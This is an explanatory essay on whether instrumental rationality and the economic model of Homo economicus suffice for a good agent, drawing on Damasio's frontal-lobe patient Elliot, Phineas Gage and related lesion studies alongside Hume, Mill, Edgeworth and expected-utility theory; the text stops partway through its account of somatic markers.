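# Is instrumental rationality enough to make a good agent? Frontal-lobe patients and Homo economicus

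## What do "instrumental rationality" and "Homo economicus" mean?

To be instrumentally rational is to take suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. *Homo economicus*, or economic man, is economic theory's model of an agent who is consistent, self-interested and calculating. A case from neurology raises a puzzle for both ideas. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a man with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes who reasoned well on test after test but still ruined his life. The man is called EVR in the journal papers and Elliot in Damasio's 1994 book. Damasio concluded that calculation without emotion does not make a rational agent, and other writers have used patients like Elliot as evidence against *Homo economicus*.

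Whether either conclusion follows depends on the meaning of "rational agent", and people on both sides tend to use the term in several senses at once.

### Four claims that people run together

Calling an agent rational can mean that it takes the means to its ends, has coherent preferences, has self-interested ends, or decides by explicit calculation. Critics of economics have often attacked these ideas together. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, reported a long-standing complaint that economists take man to be "selfish and money-grubbing" and "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Neither trait implies the other, because selfishness concerns what a person wants and lightning calculation concerns how the person decides.

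Suppose Ana wants her sister's children to go to university. She ranks every use of her wages by how much it helps them do so, and she never reverses the ranking. Her preferences are coherent and she takes the means to her end, but that end is not her own interest. Bruno, a shopkeeper, cares only about himself. He adds 40 per cent to the cost of everything because his father did, and this happens to earn him about as much as any pricing scheme he could work out, so he gets what he wants with almost no calculation.

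People like Ana appear in experiments. *Homo economicus* (Rodriguez-Sickert, 2009) describes one by James Andreoni and John Miller, based on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous other. Andreoni and Miller varied how much it cost to give. Most players gave money away, and their choices still satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the formal test of whether someone choosing within a budget could be maximising something.

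Means-taking is harder to separate from coherence, because taking the means one believes necessary is itself a way of being coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines the failure as intending an end, believing one will reach it only if one intends a certain means, and not intending that means. The word "only" matters because someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is still coherent if she plans to go by sea.

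The philosopher John Broome gives an example of genuine instrumental irrationality. A hotel is on fire, and a guest who intends to live knows that the open window is the only way out. The guest sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. The guest's ranking of outcomes, which puts living above burning, may be sound, but the guest fails to act on it.

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Prague and Prague to Lisbon. Whenever someone offers to switch the ticket to a city the traveller prefers, the traveller pays the fee and rebooks correctly. Each step is a suitable means to what the traveller wants at that moment, but no single ranking of the three cities fits all the choices.

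"Rational" can also mean either coherent with a person's attitudes or supported by the reasons the person has. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin acts coherently when he reaches for the bottle, but on many views he has no reason to drink what is in it. A madman who wants a nuclear war, and knows which button will start one, acts coherently when he presses it. Anyone who objects that he ought not to press it has to hold that some ends are worth having and others are not, whatever people desire.

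### Hume on reason and ends

David Hume denied that reason could support any such objection. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reasoning uncovers relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or relations of cause and effect. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will pay a debt, but the total leads him to act only because he already wants something, such as to be clear of the debt. If we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, knowing how they were connected would not change what we did.

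For Hume, then, the impulse to act comes from a passion, his word for both desires and emotions, and reasoning only directs it. He also argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. Because reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot oppose a passion either. He therefore concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also holds that reason cannot find fault with a passion as such, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything and so cannot be false. People can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it misjudges causes and chooses means too weak for the end, but in both cases the fault is really in the belief. So, for Hume, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, to choose one's own total ruin to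 spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits to be the lesser good.

That last example bears on patients who wreck their own prospects. On one version of the view now named after Hume, people ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest desires taken as a whole, so a person who knowingly chooses ruin against those desires is open to criticism. Hume did not grant even this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that Hume was a "Humean", and many philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. The burning hotel example is awkward for Hume on this reading, because the guest has no false belief but has plainly gone wrong somewhere.

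Hume argues that calm passions, such as benevolence, love of life and the general appetite for good, cause so little stir in the mind that people mistake them for reason. He describes strength of mind as the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones. On this account, a person with no passions at all would have no motive to choose anything. This is a stronger claim than Damasio's, and a man who still makes decisions, though bad ones, does not illustrate it.

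### From Mill to revealed preference

Economists became neutral about ends only gradually. The original economic man, who appears in an essay John Stuart Mill published in October 1836 (Vienneau, 2008), had one end, which was money. In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, the 1844 collection that reprinted the essay, Mill wrote that political economy considers man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it. Even this economic man was not entirely prudent, because Mill also gave him a dislike of work and a desire to enjoy costly pleasures now, which he included because they constantly work against the pursuit of wealth.

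Mill knew this was an abstraction and defended it as one. He wrote that no political economist was "ever so absurd" as to think people are really like that. He argued that when several causes combine to produce an effect, we have to study each one separately before putting them together, as astronomers had to know the separate forces on a planet before they could explain its path. He compared the definition of economic man to Euclid's line, which has length but no breadth. Conclusions drawn from it hold in the abstract, and anyone applying them has to correct for other motives. They do not apply at all where wealth is not the main object. Mill also regretted that economists did not print the definition at the front of their books, as geometers did, where it would be less likely to be forgotten.

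According to Rodriguez-Sickert, Mill's opponents in the historical school of economics coined "economic man" as a term of abuse, and one critic, J. K. Ingram, wrote of a "money-making animal".

In Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) the desire for wealth widens into self-interest in general. Francis Edgeworth, an economist who wanted to treat pleasure as physicists treat energy, laid it down as the first principle of economics that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". He applied the principle to what he called war and contract, meaning action without and with the consent of the others affected. Like Mill, he did not think it true of actual people. Between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian he placed a whole range of agents for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In modern notation such an agent maximises

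U = (own happiness) + λ × (happiness of others),

where λ is 0 for the egoist and 1 for the utilitarian. Edgeworth judged that the typical person of the nineteenth century fell in between, "for the most part an impure egoist". Any fixed λ gives a coherent agent. The size of λ settles how selfish the agent is and has no bearing on consistency.

Edgeworth also separated ends from calculation. A utilitarian need not always think about the general good, and may serve it better by forgetting it for a while. Similarly, a student with an hour to prove a theorem does well to think through various possible premises instead of focusing only on the conclusion. Edgeworth's test of a person's ultimate end was what they would choose on reflection, "in a cool moment".

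Nobody could measure pleasure, so as long as utility meant a quantity of satisfaction, no one could check whether a person's actions maximised it. *Is the model of human nature in economics fundamentally flawed?*, by Hay and Menzies, describes how economists dealt with this problem. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen showed that the standard results about consumers needed only a ranking of options, with no quantities. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, hoping to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). His rules, known as revealed preference theory, apply to choices themselves. If a shopper buys A when B was affordable, the shopper should buy B only when they can't afford A. The theory requires only that choices be consistent, whatever the shopper's reasons for wanting A, and no longer assumes that people pursue wealth,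 pleasure or their own interests.

A theory this thin is hard to refute because, as Rodriguez-Sickert observes, one can make up a maximisation story after the fact for any behaviour. To get predictions, economists also assume that preferences stay stable over time, that institutions do not shape them, and very often that they are selfish. Economic man therefore remains an egoist in much of working economics, although the axioms no longer require it. The theory also gives us no way to identify what is wrong with Broome's hotel guest. The guest could have gone through the window and stayed on the sill, so the guest has revealed a preference for staying. Amartya Sen wrote that a person with only one consistent ordering for every purpose "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

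### The axioms and a gamble

A ranking is coherent when the preferences behind it are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When there are finitely many outcomes and both conditions hold, the preferences can be represented by a utility function u, a scale on which u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. The traveller with the three cities has no such scale, because it would require u(Lisbon) > u(Rome) > u(Prague) > u(Lisbon), and u(Lisbon) cannot be greater than itself.

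So far the numbers express nothing but order: 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 1 describe the same agent. Under uncertainty the gaps between them begin to matter. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + … + pₙu(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities given the act. The rule is to choose the act with the highest figure.

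An agent can take £400 for certain or toss a coin that pays £1,000 or nothing. The toss pays £500 on average. If the agent's utility is the square root of the money, each extra pound is worth a little less than the one before. The certain £400 has a utility of 20, while the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 31.6 + ½ × 0, or 15.8, so the agent takes the £400. This agent would swap the toss for any certain sum above £250. A second agent, whose utility equals the number of pounds, compares 400 with 500 and tosses the coin. Both agents are coherent, and neither is making a mistake. The calculation would be the same if the winnings went to famine relief and the agent's utility depended on how much the relief fund received. An agent who always picked the option with the higher expected utility by feel, in half a second, would fit the formula as well as one who worked it out on paper.

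The formula rules out some combinations of choices. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's choices among gambles fit it if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when a third is mixed into both in the same proportion. Someone who prefers the certain £400 to the toss, but prefers a 5 per cent chance of £1,000 to a 10 per cent chance of £400, violates independence. The second pair is the first pair with a 90 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each option, so no utility function fits both choices.

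The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility as an account of how people should decide, while economists have often used it to describe how they do decide. A person who chooses incoherently is evidence against the description but not against the standard. Challenging the standard would require a person who met it in full and still lived badly, so it matters a great deal whether Elliot was such a person.

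### What a "good agent" might be

"Living badly" is also ambiguous, because an agent can be good in several senses. It may be effective, meaning that it gets what it wants, whatever that is; prudent, meaning that it looks after its own interests over the years, including interests it does not feel today; socially competent, meaning that it keeps jobs and friends and can tell whom to trust; or moral. A successful swindler can be effective, prudent and socially gifted without being moral. Someone who dies for a cause may be moral, and effective too if the cause wins, but is hardly prudent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kant's examples of a doctor who intends to cure and a poisoner who intends to kill. Each is incoherent in the same way if he fails to intend the means he thinks necessary.

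Economists who defend the bare theory have effectiveness in mind, or something weaker. A reviewer of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books says that most people think the choice of ends is not the economist's business, and that the minimal demand is consistency. Damasio had prudence and social competence in mind. Elliot did striking damage to his own future and to his dealings with other people. Critics who object to the selfishness of economic man are usually thinking of social competence or morality, and Kantians are thinking of morality.

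The two sides are therefore often arguing about different things. An economist who replies that Elliot's choices may have been consistent has not answered Damasio, who never claimed that Elliot broke transitivity. Equally, bankruptcy is not evidence of inconsistency. What Elliot wanted, however, matters to both sides. If he still wanted a steady job and a lasting marriage but could not bring himself to do what they required, he failed even as an effective agent, and the economist has to explain that failure. If he had stopped caring about them, a strict follower of Hume has no grounds to criticize him, and anyone who thinks he went wrong must appeal to prudence or some other standard for judging ends.

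He might also have failed before he had to rank anything. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines practical reason as the capacity to resolve, by reflection, the question of what one is to do. In daily life that question seldom comes with a list of options and probabilities. In an example from Hay and Menzies, someone shopping for a refrigerator with no idea how prices vary has to decide how long to keep looking without yet having anything definite to maximise. Practical judgement is the ability to settle what to do in a real situation where the options, the stakes and the stopping point are not given. A person could lose it and still do well on any test that supplies all three.

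### Where the damage lies

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. It lies above the eye sockets and extends up the inner walls where the two hemispheres face each other. Brain scans can show the area becoming active while a healthy person makes a decision, but that activity may not contribute to the decision. A lesion study can show whether an ability depends on the area by comparing people who have lost the tissue with people who have not. If patients with vmPFC damage lose the ability, and patients with equally large damage elsewhere keep it, the area was probably necessary for it. This inference can be wrong because strokes and tumours are not confined by anatomical borders and often cut fibres that connect distant regions, and because researchers rarely have test results from before the injury.

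## What did Damasio's patients keep, and what did they lose?

Damasio met Elliot only after surgeons had operated on his brain, so he had to learn what Elliot had been like before from his work history, his relatives and Elliot himself. By all accounts Elliot had done well. He was the comptroller of a home-building firm and was happily married with two children. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was also a leader in his community.

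Then he began to have severe headaches and found it hard to concentrate. He seemed to lose his sense of responsibility, and colleagues had to finish or correct his work. Damasio attributes these changes to a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes that cover the brain, in *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of *Descartes' Error* (1994). The tumour had grown to the size of a small orange just above the nasal cavities and was pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it when Elliot was 35, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. He could move, talk and remember as well as before, but his family and friends found him a different person.

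### Elliot after the operation

According to Loring and Meador's *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006), Elliot went back to work after three months. He needed prompting to get going in the morning and could not keep to a schedule at work. He would carry on with a task when he needed to switch to another, or drop it for something that interested him more.

Damasio illustrates Elliot's typical behaviour with the task of sorting a client's papers. Elliot would understand every document and know how to group them. But he might stop at one paper and read it closely for the rest of the day, or spend the afternoon wondering whether to sort by date, size or relevance to the case. Damasio remarks that Elliot was doing the step he was stuck on too well, to the detriment of the whole job. Close reading and careful classification are both good means, but Elliot could not settle how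 much of either was worth doing for the job.

Elliot had the same trouble outside work. Damasio's 1985 report with Paul Eslinger, quoted by Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describes how he would go over each restaurant's seating, menu, atmosphere and management, drive round to see how busy each one was, and still fail to pick one. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he could take two hours or more. This looks like a caricature of economic man, who compares every option on every dimension, but economic man does make a choice. Elliot was closer to Hay and Menzies's refrigerator shopper, who has to decide how long to keep looking.

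He researched brands and prices before buying even the smallest things, and on some days he did little but shave and wash his hair. He also hoarded. Loring and Meador list dead houseplants, six broken fans, five broken televisions and three bags of empty orange juice cans among the things he kept.

All this deliberation did not make him careful with money. He put his entire savings into a building partnership with a former colleague whom the company had fired, although family and friends warned him against it. The business failed and he went bankrupt. His wife left him. He then married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and soon divorced again. Later he thought of marrying a socialite 14 years older than him, while trying to persuade her to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

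The accounts differ on how he left his job. Loring and Meador write that he quit to join the partnership and that other employers then fired him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. In *Descartes' Error*, his employer fires him first, after he has ignored repeated advice, and the business ventures follow. The difference matters a little because leaving a good job for a bad investment would have been a poor choice, but if he was fired because he couldn't get through the work, he may not have chosen anything.

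By the time Damasio saw him, Elliot was living in the custody of a sibling and the authorities had refused him disability benefits. Several professionals had declared his mental faculties intact, which made him look lazy at best and at worst as if he were faking an illness. An earlier evaluation had attributed his troubles to emotional and psychological adjustment and recommended psychotherapy, which did not help. Damasio argued that Elliot's decisions were disastrous far more consistently than the occasional bad decisions all clever people make, and that he did not learn from the disasters. The authorities restored his benefits.

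Damasio also had scans showing that, on the left side, Elliot had lost tissue only on the underside and inner wall of the frontal lobe. On the right, he had lost the same areas and the white matter in the core of the lobe. Without those connecting fibres, a large part of the right frontal cortex could no longer work. The damage was worst in the vmPFC but extended well beyond it, and nobody can tell from his case alone how much of his trouble came from the other damage.

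### Phineas Gage

Damasio saw Elliot as a modern version of Phineas Gage, a foreman building a railway in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove Gage's tamping iron, a rod for packing sand over blasting powder, through the left side of his skull. He survived and could soon walk and talk. There is little evidence for the claim, made in most textbooks, that his personality never recovered.

The 1848 report by Gage's doctor, John Harlow, was mainly about Gage's survival. It included a few hints of something odd, such as Gage's refusal to take $1,000 for some pebbles he had picked up. Two years later Henry Bigelow of Harvard examined Gage and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Most doctors believed Bigelow. Loring and Meador report that 11 of the 14 articles that cited the case in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow, and that none of the 14 mentioned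 a change in behaviour. So for twenty years Gage was a standard example of how little harm frontal damage was thought to do.

Harlow published the description most often quoted today in 1868, after Gage had died. He described Gage as fitful, profane and obstinate, a man who made plans and dropped them, and who had changed so much that his employers would not take him back. Harlow had studied under a professor who thought phrenology might have some merit, while Bigelow had trained in the opposing school, which held that the brain worked as a whole. Each found roughly what his training would have led him to expect. Nobody gave Gage anything like a modern test, and researchers have had to reconstruct the damage from his skull.

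Gage later worked with horses and spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote the fullest history of the case, takes this as evidence that Gage regained many of his social skills. If so, Harlow's famous passage describes only the early period after his injury. But a coach driver has a route and a timetable, so the job may have given Gage the structure that Elliot could not give himself.

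### What Elliot could still do

Elliot's case is far better evidence than Gage's because psychologists tested him at length. Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, higher than that of about nine people in ten. His performance IQ, which is measured with puzzles and patterns instead of words, was 108, and he scored 140 on a standard memory scale. Damasio describes his intellect as superior, which is true of his verbal ability and memory, but his performance IQ was within the ordinary range.

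Damasio expected Elliot to fail the few tests known to be sensitive to frontal damage. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the rule from being told whether each card is right. The examiner changes the rule each round without notice, and patients with frontal damage tend to stick to the old one. Elliot completed all six rounds in only 70 cards, which most patients with frontal damage cannot do. He remembered groups of letters perfectly while counting backwards. He also made sensible estimates when asked questions like how many giraffes there are in New York City, which a person has to work out from the little they know about zoos. His personality inventory was normal.

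Elliot seems to have still known how people ought to behave. Eslinger and Damasio asked him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain to get away with it, and what he would do with shares in a company whose recent performance he knew. He answered much as the laboratory staff would have. They also gave him a story about a psychiatrist who refuses to treat a patient after learning that the patient had resorted to cannibalism to survive. Elliot replied that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat people and not to judge them.

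*Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) examined a patient's social knowledge with five tests, which Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error*.

To test whether Elliot could generate options, an examiner read him four awkward situations. In one, a man has broken his wife's flowerpot and wants to keep her from getting angry. Elliot had to think of things the man could do, and the examiner counted his different relevant answers before and after prompts such as "What else can he do?" Elliot did as well as the comparison group both before and after the prompts.

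The test of foreseeing consequences used four temptations, such as a bank teller handing over too much money. Elliot had to say what the person being tempted would think and what would happen next. His score depended on how often he mentioned consequences without being asked. He scored higher than the comparison group.

In the means-ends test, Elliot heard the start and end of ten stories and had to supply the middle. In one story, someone moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with many good friends. The score is the number of effective steps that lead to the ending. Damasio says only that Elliot performed impeccably.

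In a test of predicting social outcomes, Elliot looked at 30 cartoons of people interacting and chose which of three panels was most likely to come next. He did as well as healthy people.

The moral reasoning test was a version of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's interview, which includes the question of whether a man should steal a drug to keep his wife from dying. Examiners score how people justify their answer rather than the answer itself. The scale runs from stage 1, where people think about obedience and punishment, to stage 5, where they appeal to a social contract and individual rights. Elliot scored between stage 4, where people appeal to upholding the social order, and stage 5. Damasio notes that only 11 per cent of middle-class American men have moved past the conventional stages, 3 and 4, by the age of 36.

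The means-ends result bears most directly on instrumental rationality, but it shows only that Elliot could identify suitable means. To be instrumentally rational, he would also have had to take them. Broome's guest on the windowsill of the burning hotel would do well on the test too, because the guest knows that the window is the way out.

At the end of one session, after producing many workable options, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

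Damasio points out that only the moral interview required Elliot to choose an answer to a dilemma. In the other tests he had to think of possibilities or say what was likely to happen. No one responded to his proposals, whereas in life the wife whose flowerpot was broken would have replied, and Elliot would have needed new options after each reply. The tests also compressed events that would take days or weeks, and they relied mostly on words. Damasio concluded that Elliot's reasoning went wrong late, at or near the point of choosing.

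While concentrating on Elliot's intelligence, Damasio had overlooked how little emotion he showed. Elliot told the story of his own ruin without any distress, and Damasio felt that he was suffering more from it than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot told him that subjects which had once moved him no longer did. Damasio suspected that without feeling, no option mattered more to Elliot than any other. He developed this idea into the theory of somatic markers, which are bodily or emotional signals, learned from past outcomes, that tag options as good or bad.

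### Two people injured in infancy

Elliot had 35 years to learn how people behave before he lost frontal-lobe tissue. Loring and Meador describe a woman and a man, both young adults whom Damasio's group studied at the University of Iowa, who had no such chance. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. Surgeons removed a tumour from the man's right frontal lobe when he was three months old.

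Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had siblings who turned out well. The woman's parents noticed when she was three that punishment had no effect on her. By 14 she was in the first of several treatment facilities. She stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly, and had a baby at 18 whose needs she ignored. The man got through school with only moderate trouble, but after he left and nobody organised his day, he watched television, ran up large debts and committed badly planned petty thefts. Neither could keep a job or make a realistic plan for the future.

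The two patients scored in the normal range on most tests of knowledge, arithmetic, memory and language, as Elliot did. Unlike him, they did badly on the social tests. They thought of few responses to awkward situations and reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do. The Iowa researchers suggested that the two had never acquired the social knowledge that people injured as adults can still recite.

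There were only two patients, and their injuries differed. The woman had damage on both sides that included the vmPFC, while the man's was only on the right and extended well up the outside of the lobe. Both also failed most trials of the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from peg to peg, so their trouble went beyond social knowledge. Price and colleagues (1990) had earlier found social and moral development stuck at an immature stage in two other adults with early damage to both frontal lobes. But one of those patients had needed punctures in the fluid-filled spaces of his brain as a newborn and had later received several psychiatric diagnoses, including paranoid schizophrenia.

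If the Iowa researchers are right, the early cases are weaker evidence than Elliot's on whether instrumental rationality is enough. Someone who does not know how friendships or jobs work will choose poor means however well they reason, but Elliot knew how they work and still chose badly.

### How intact was Elliot's reasoning?

Damasio found that Elliot and similar patients kept their intelligence, memory, attention and language, but he wrote in *Descartes' Error* that in such patients "the powers of reason and the experience of emotion decline together". He counted reaching a decision as part of reasoning, so in his view Elliot's reasoning was damaged, although people who cite Elliot often describe a perfect reasoner who lacked only feeling. Damasio even allowed that Elliot might have a subtle defect of working memory that kept him from holding the options in mind for long enough to choose.

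Such a defect would have been hard to detect with these tests, because somebody else decided what the problem was and when Elliot had done enough. In the flowerpot problem, he knew from the start that the aim was to keep the wife from getting angry. In the story about the new neighbourhood, he knew the ending. In the card test, he was told after every card whether he was right.

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, two British neuropsychologists, designed tests without this support. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, they had noticed that standard tests rarely require people to organise themselves for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. In their Multiple Errands Test, patients go to a real shopping centre with a list of errands and some rules, and work out for themselves what to do when.

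Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, compared three patients with healthy people on a set of errands. All three patients scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of other frontal-lobe tests. The errands were fairly simple, but the patients worked inefficiently and broke the rules. Both here and in a second test with several open-ended tasks, they typically spent too long on one thing, much as Elliot did with his client's papers.

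Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them reminded them. On this account, a person reads one document all day because the plan to sort doesn't come back to mind, not because he has decided that reading matters more. This explanation doesn't require a loss of emotion, so it is a rival to Damasio's, at least for the afternoons spent reading. It works less well for the restaurants, because a man driving from one to the next presumably remembers that he wants dinner.

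The three patients' head injuries damaged other areas besides the vmPFC, so they are not a close match for Elliot. A 2007 study by Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel and others, which used the errands test, offers a better match. Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that this study linked the difficulty specifically to vmPFC damage.

In 1997 Vinod Goel and colleagues found similar problems when they asked patients to plan a family's finances. The patients had trouble finding workable solutions and putting together a feasible plan for saving. They also tended to stop before filling in the details, whereas Elliot could not stop deliberating when choosing a restaurant. In both cases, the patients failed to judge when they had thought enough. The comparison with Elliot is loose, however, because Schneider and Koenigs class these people as vmPFC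 patients, but Goel and his colleagues described them as having focal lesions of the prefrontal cortex, a much larger region.

Two other studies in Schneider and Koenigs's review involved vmPFC patients more like him. In one, people had to search for an apartment, and the patients took longer than healthy people but came up with fewer feasible solutions. In the other, published in 2017, people had to solve open-ended problems such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. The vmPFC patients thought of fewer valid options than the comparison groups.

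That last finding contradicts Elliot's result on the flowerpot problem and others like it. Prompting cannot explain the difference, because Elliot had matched the comparison group before the examiner prompted him. He may have been unusual, since a man with his verbal ability could probably answer questions like these better than most patients, and perhaps better than he could act in real life.

### Reading other people

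Saver and Damasio's tests also left open whether Elliot could read faces and gestures. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested this ability in 20 patients whose damage included the vmPFC, nine with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. Most of the patients were veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. They all took a shortened set of four tests based mostly on drawings and cartoons, with 37 questions in all.

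Healthy people averaged 24.6 correct answers. The ten patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, who most resemble Elliot, averaged 17.8, and guessing would have produced about 11. The vmPFC group as a whole had trouble picking out drawings that expressed the same emotion as a given face or posture, and finding the missing panel in a cartoon story. The nine patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not score significantly worse than healthy people, but the study could have missed a modest deficit in such a small group.

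The vmPFC patients did not differ significantly from healthy people at predicting what would happen next in a cartoon. Elliot's normal score on this test is therefore what one would expect of a patient like him. He had not taken the other three tests, and his score on this one does not show that he could tell an honest face from a shifty one. In an earlier case report, a woman with an injury to the underside of the frontal lobes had failed even the prediction test.

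*Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* used a more lifelike test. Viewers watched 30 videotaped scenes of real people, not actors, and judged things like how intimate the people were or who had the higher status. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes, also had difficulty with this test.

A person who misreads others will make bad social decisions even with sound preferences and logic, because the decisions rest on wrong information. Some of Elliot's troubles may have started this way, but misreading people cannot fully explain his bankruptcy. His friends and family had told him plainly what they thought of his business partner, and he had no difficulty understanding language.

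There is also some evidence of weaker abstract reasoning. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 frontal patients solved a median of 7 problems on a difficult test of visual patterns, against 10 for healthy people. The six with orbitofrontal damage also had a median of 7, but their scores ranged from 1 to 10, so some did as well as a typical healthy person. The patients took the test on average less than three weeks after their injury or operation, when people are often still unwell, whereas Elliot was tested after two years of recovery. I would not put much weight on this as evidence about him, but it does count against any general claim that frontal damage does not impair abstract reasoning.

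### How typical was Elliot?

By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's and had found both poor decision-making and flat emotion in all of them. Schneider and Koenigs cite later work with a larger group that found the same two problems, along with irritability, inappropriate social behaviour and a lack of insight. Elliot fits only part of this description. His manners stayed normal, he seldom got angry, and Damasio found him charming. Eslinger and Damasio nevertheless called his condition "acquired sociopathy", which suggests a much nastier man. Damasio's group later reported that few of more than 25 patients injured as adults stole or were violent, and that their behaviour usually harmed themselves rather than others.

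In 1932 the neurologist Brickner studied a New York stockbroker who, like Elliot, had a meningioma. In removing it, the surgeon took out all the areas that Elliot lost and some others. Like Elliot, the stockbroker seemed as intelligent as before, and he could still calculate and play a good game of checkers. He spent his days at home planning a return to work but never carried out the simplest part of the plan. He was also less pleasant than Elliot, because he had become boastful and was sometimes cruel about other people, including his wife.

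The resemblance is weaker when the damage is still wider. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues (1994) describe a woman, PG, whose brain infection had destroyed much of both frontal lobes and parts of the temporal lobes. She did surprisingly well on intelligence tests and on frontal tests. But the only things she did of her own accord were eating and playing games, and she could not help picking up and using objects in front of her. Her case is another example of good scores alongside a severely disrupted life, but the extra damage makes it impossible to say which part of her behaviour came from the vmPFC.

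Patients whom researchers classify as having vmPFC damage can differ a great deal, because the vmPFC has no agreed borders and because tumours, strokes, burst aneurysms and head injuries each tend to harm different neighbouring tissue. In one study that Schneider and Koenigs include, all ten patients had had aneurysms, and in another all seven had penetrating head injuries. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* points out that most of these studies have fewer than ten patients or only one. These differences and small samples may help explain why the studies disagree. Messimeris and colleagues found that vmPFC patients were more impatient for rewards than healthy people in some studies but not in others, and the results on risk-taking also conflict.

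Some people lose a large part of their frontal lobes and do well. K.M., whose case Loring and Meador retell, fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy. He became violent and stubborn, showed poor judgement, and would set out on an errand and forget what it was. When he was 27, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes to control the seizures. K.M.'s IQ rose from 83 to 94, although he took a different version of the test the second time. His temper improved so much that six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village, and he served in the army until he had another seizure.

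The tissue Penfield removed was already damaged and causing seizures, so K.M. may have been better off without it, whereas Elliot had a successful career before his illness. No one gave K.M. the kind of tests that later patients failed, and the good reports of him come largely from people who had known him at his worst. He found work easily, but there was a wartime labour shortage. He always had money when he needed it but did not save for the future, though Loring and Meador note that the same is true of many people with healthy frontal lobes.

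## Does missing emotion explain the failure?

Elliot could list options but not choose among them, and he felt almost nothing about what had happened to him. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reasoned that the loss of emotion was probably part of the cause of the patients' decisions, because tests had found nothing else wrong that could account for them. This argument by elimination depends on the tests being able to detect other impairments, and Shallice and Burgess's shopping errands suggest that the standard tests miss a good deal.

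### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Suppose a woman lent money to a charming colleague and never got it back. Her stomach sank when she realised it was gone. On Damasio's account, her brain stores the facts of the episode across wide areas of the cortex, while the vmPFC stores a link between this kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it. The vmPFC can use that link to bring the feeling back, but it does not store the feeling itself.

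Years later another charming acquaintance asks her to invest in a business. She recalls the relevant facts and pictures what might happen. At almost the same moment the vmPFC activates emotional structures such as the amygdala, and the old state returns. Sometimes her stomach actually sinks again and her brain registers the change, which Damasio calls the body loop. At other times the vmPFC signals directly to the brain areas that register the body's condition, and they respond as if her stomach had sunk. Damasio believes this "as if" loop evolved later and may now be the more common of the two.

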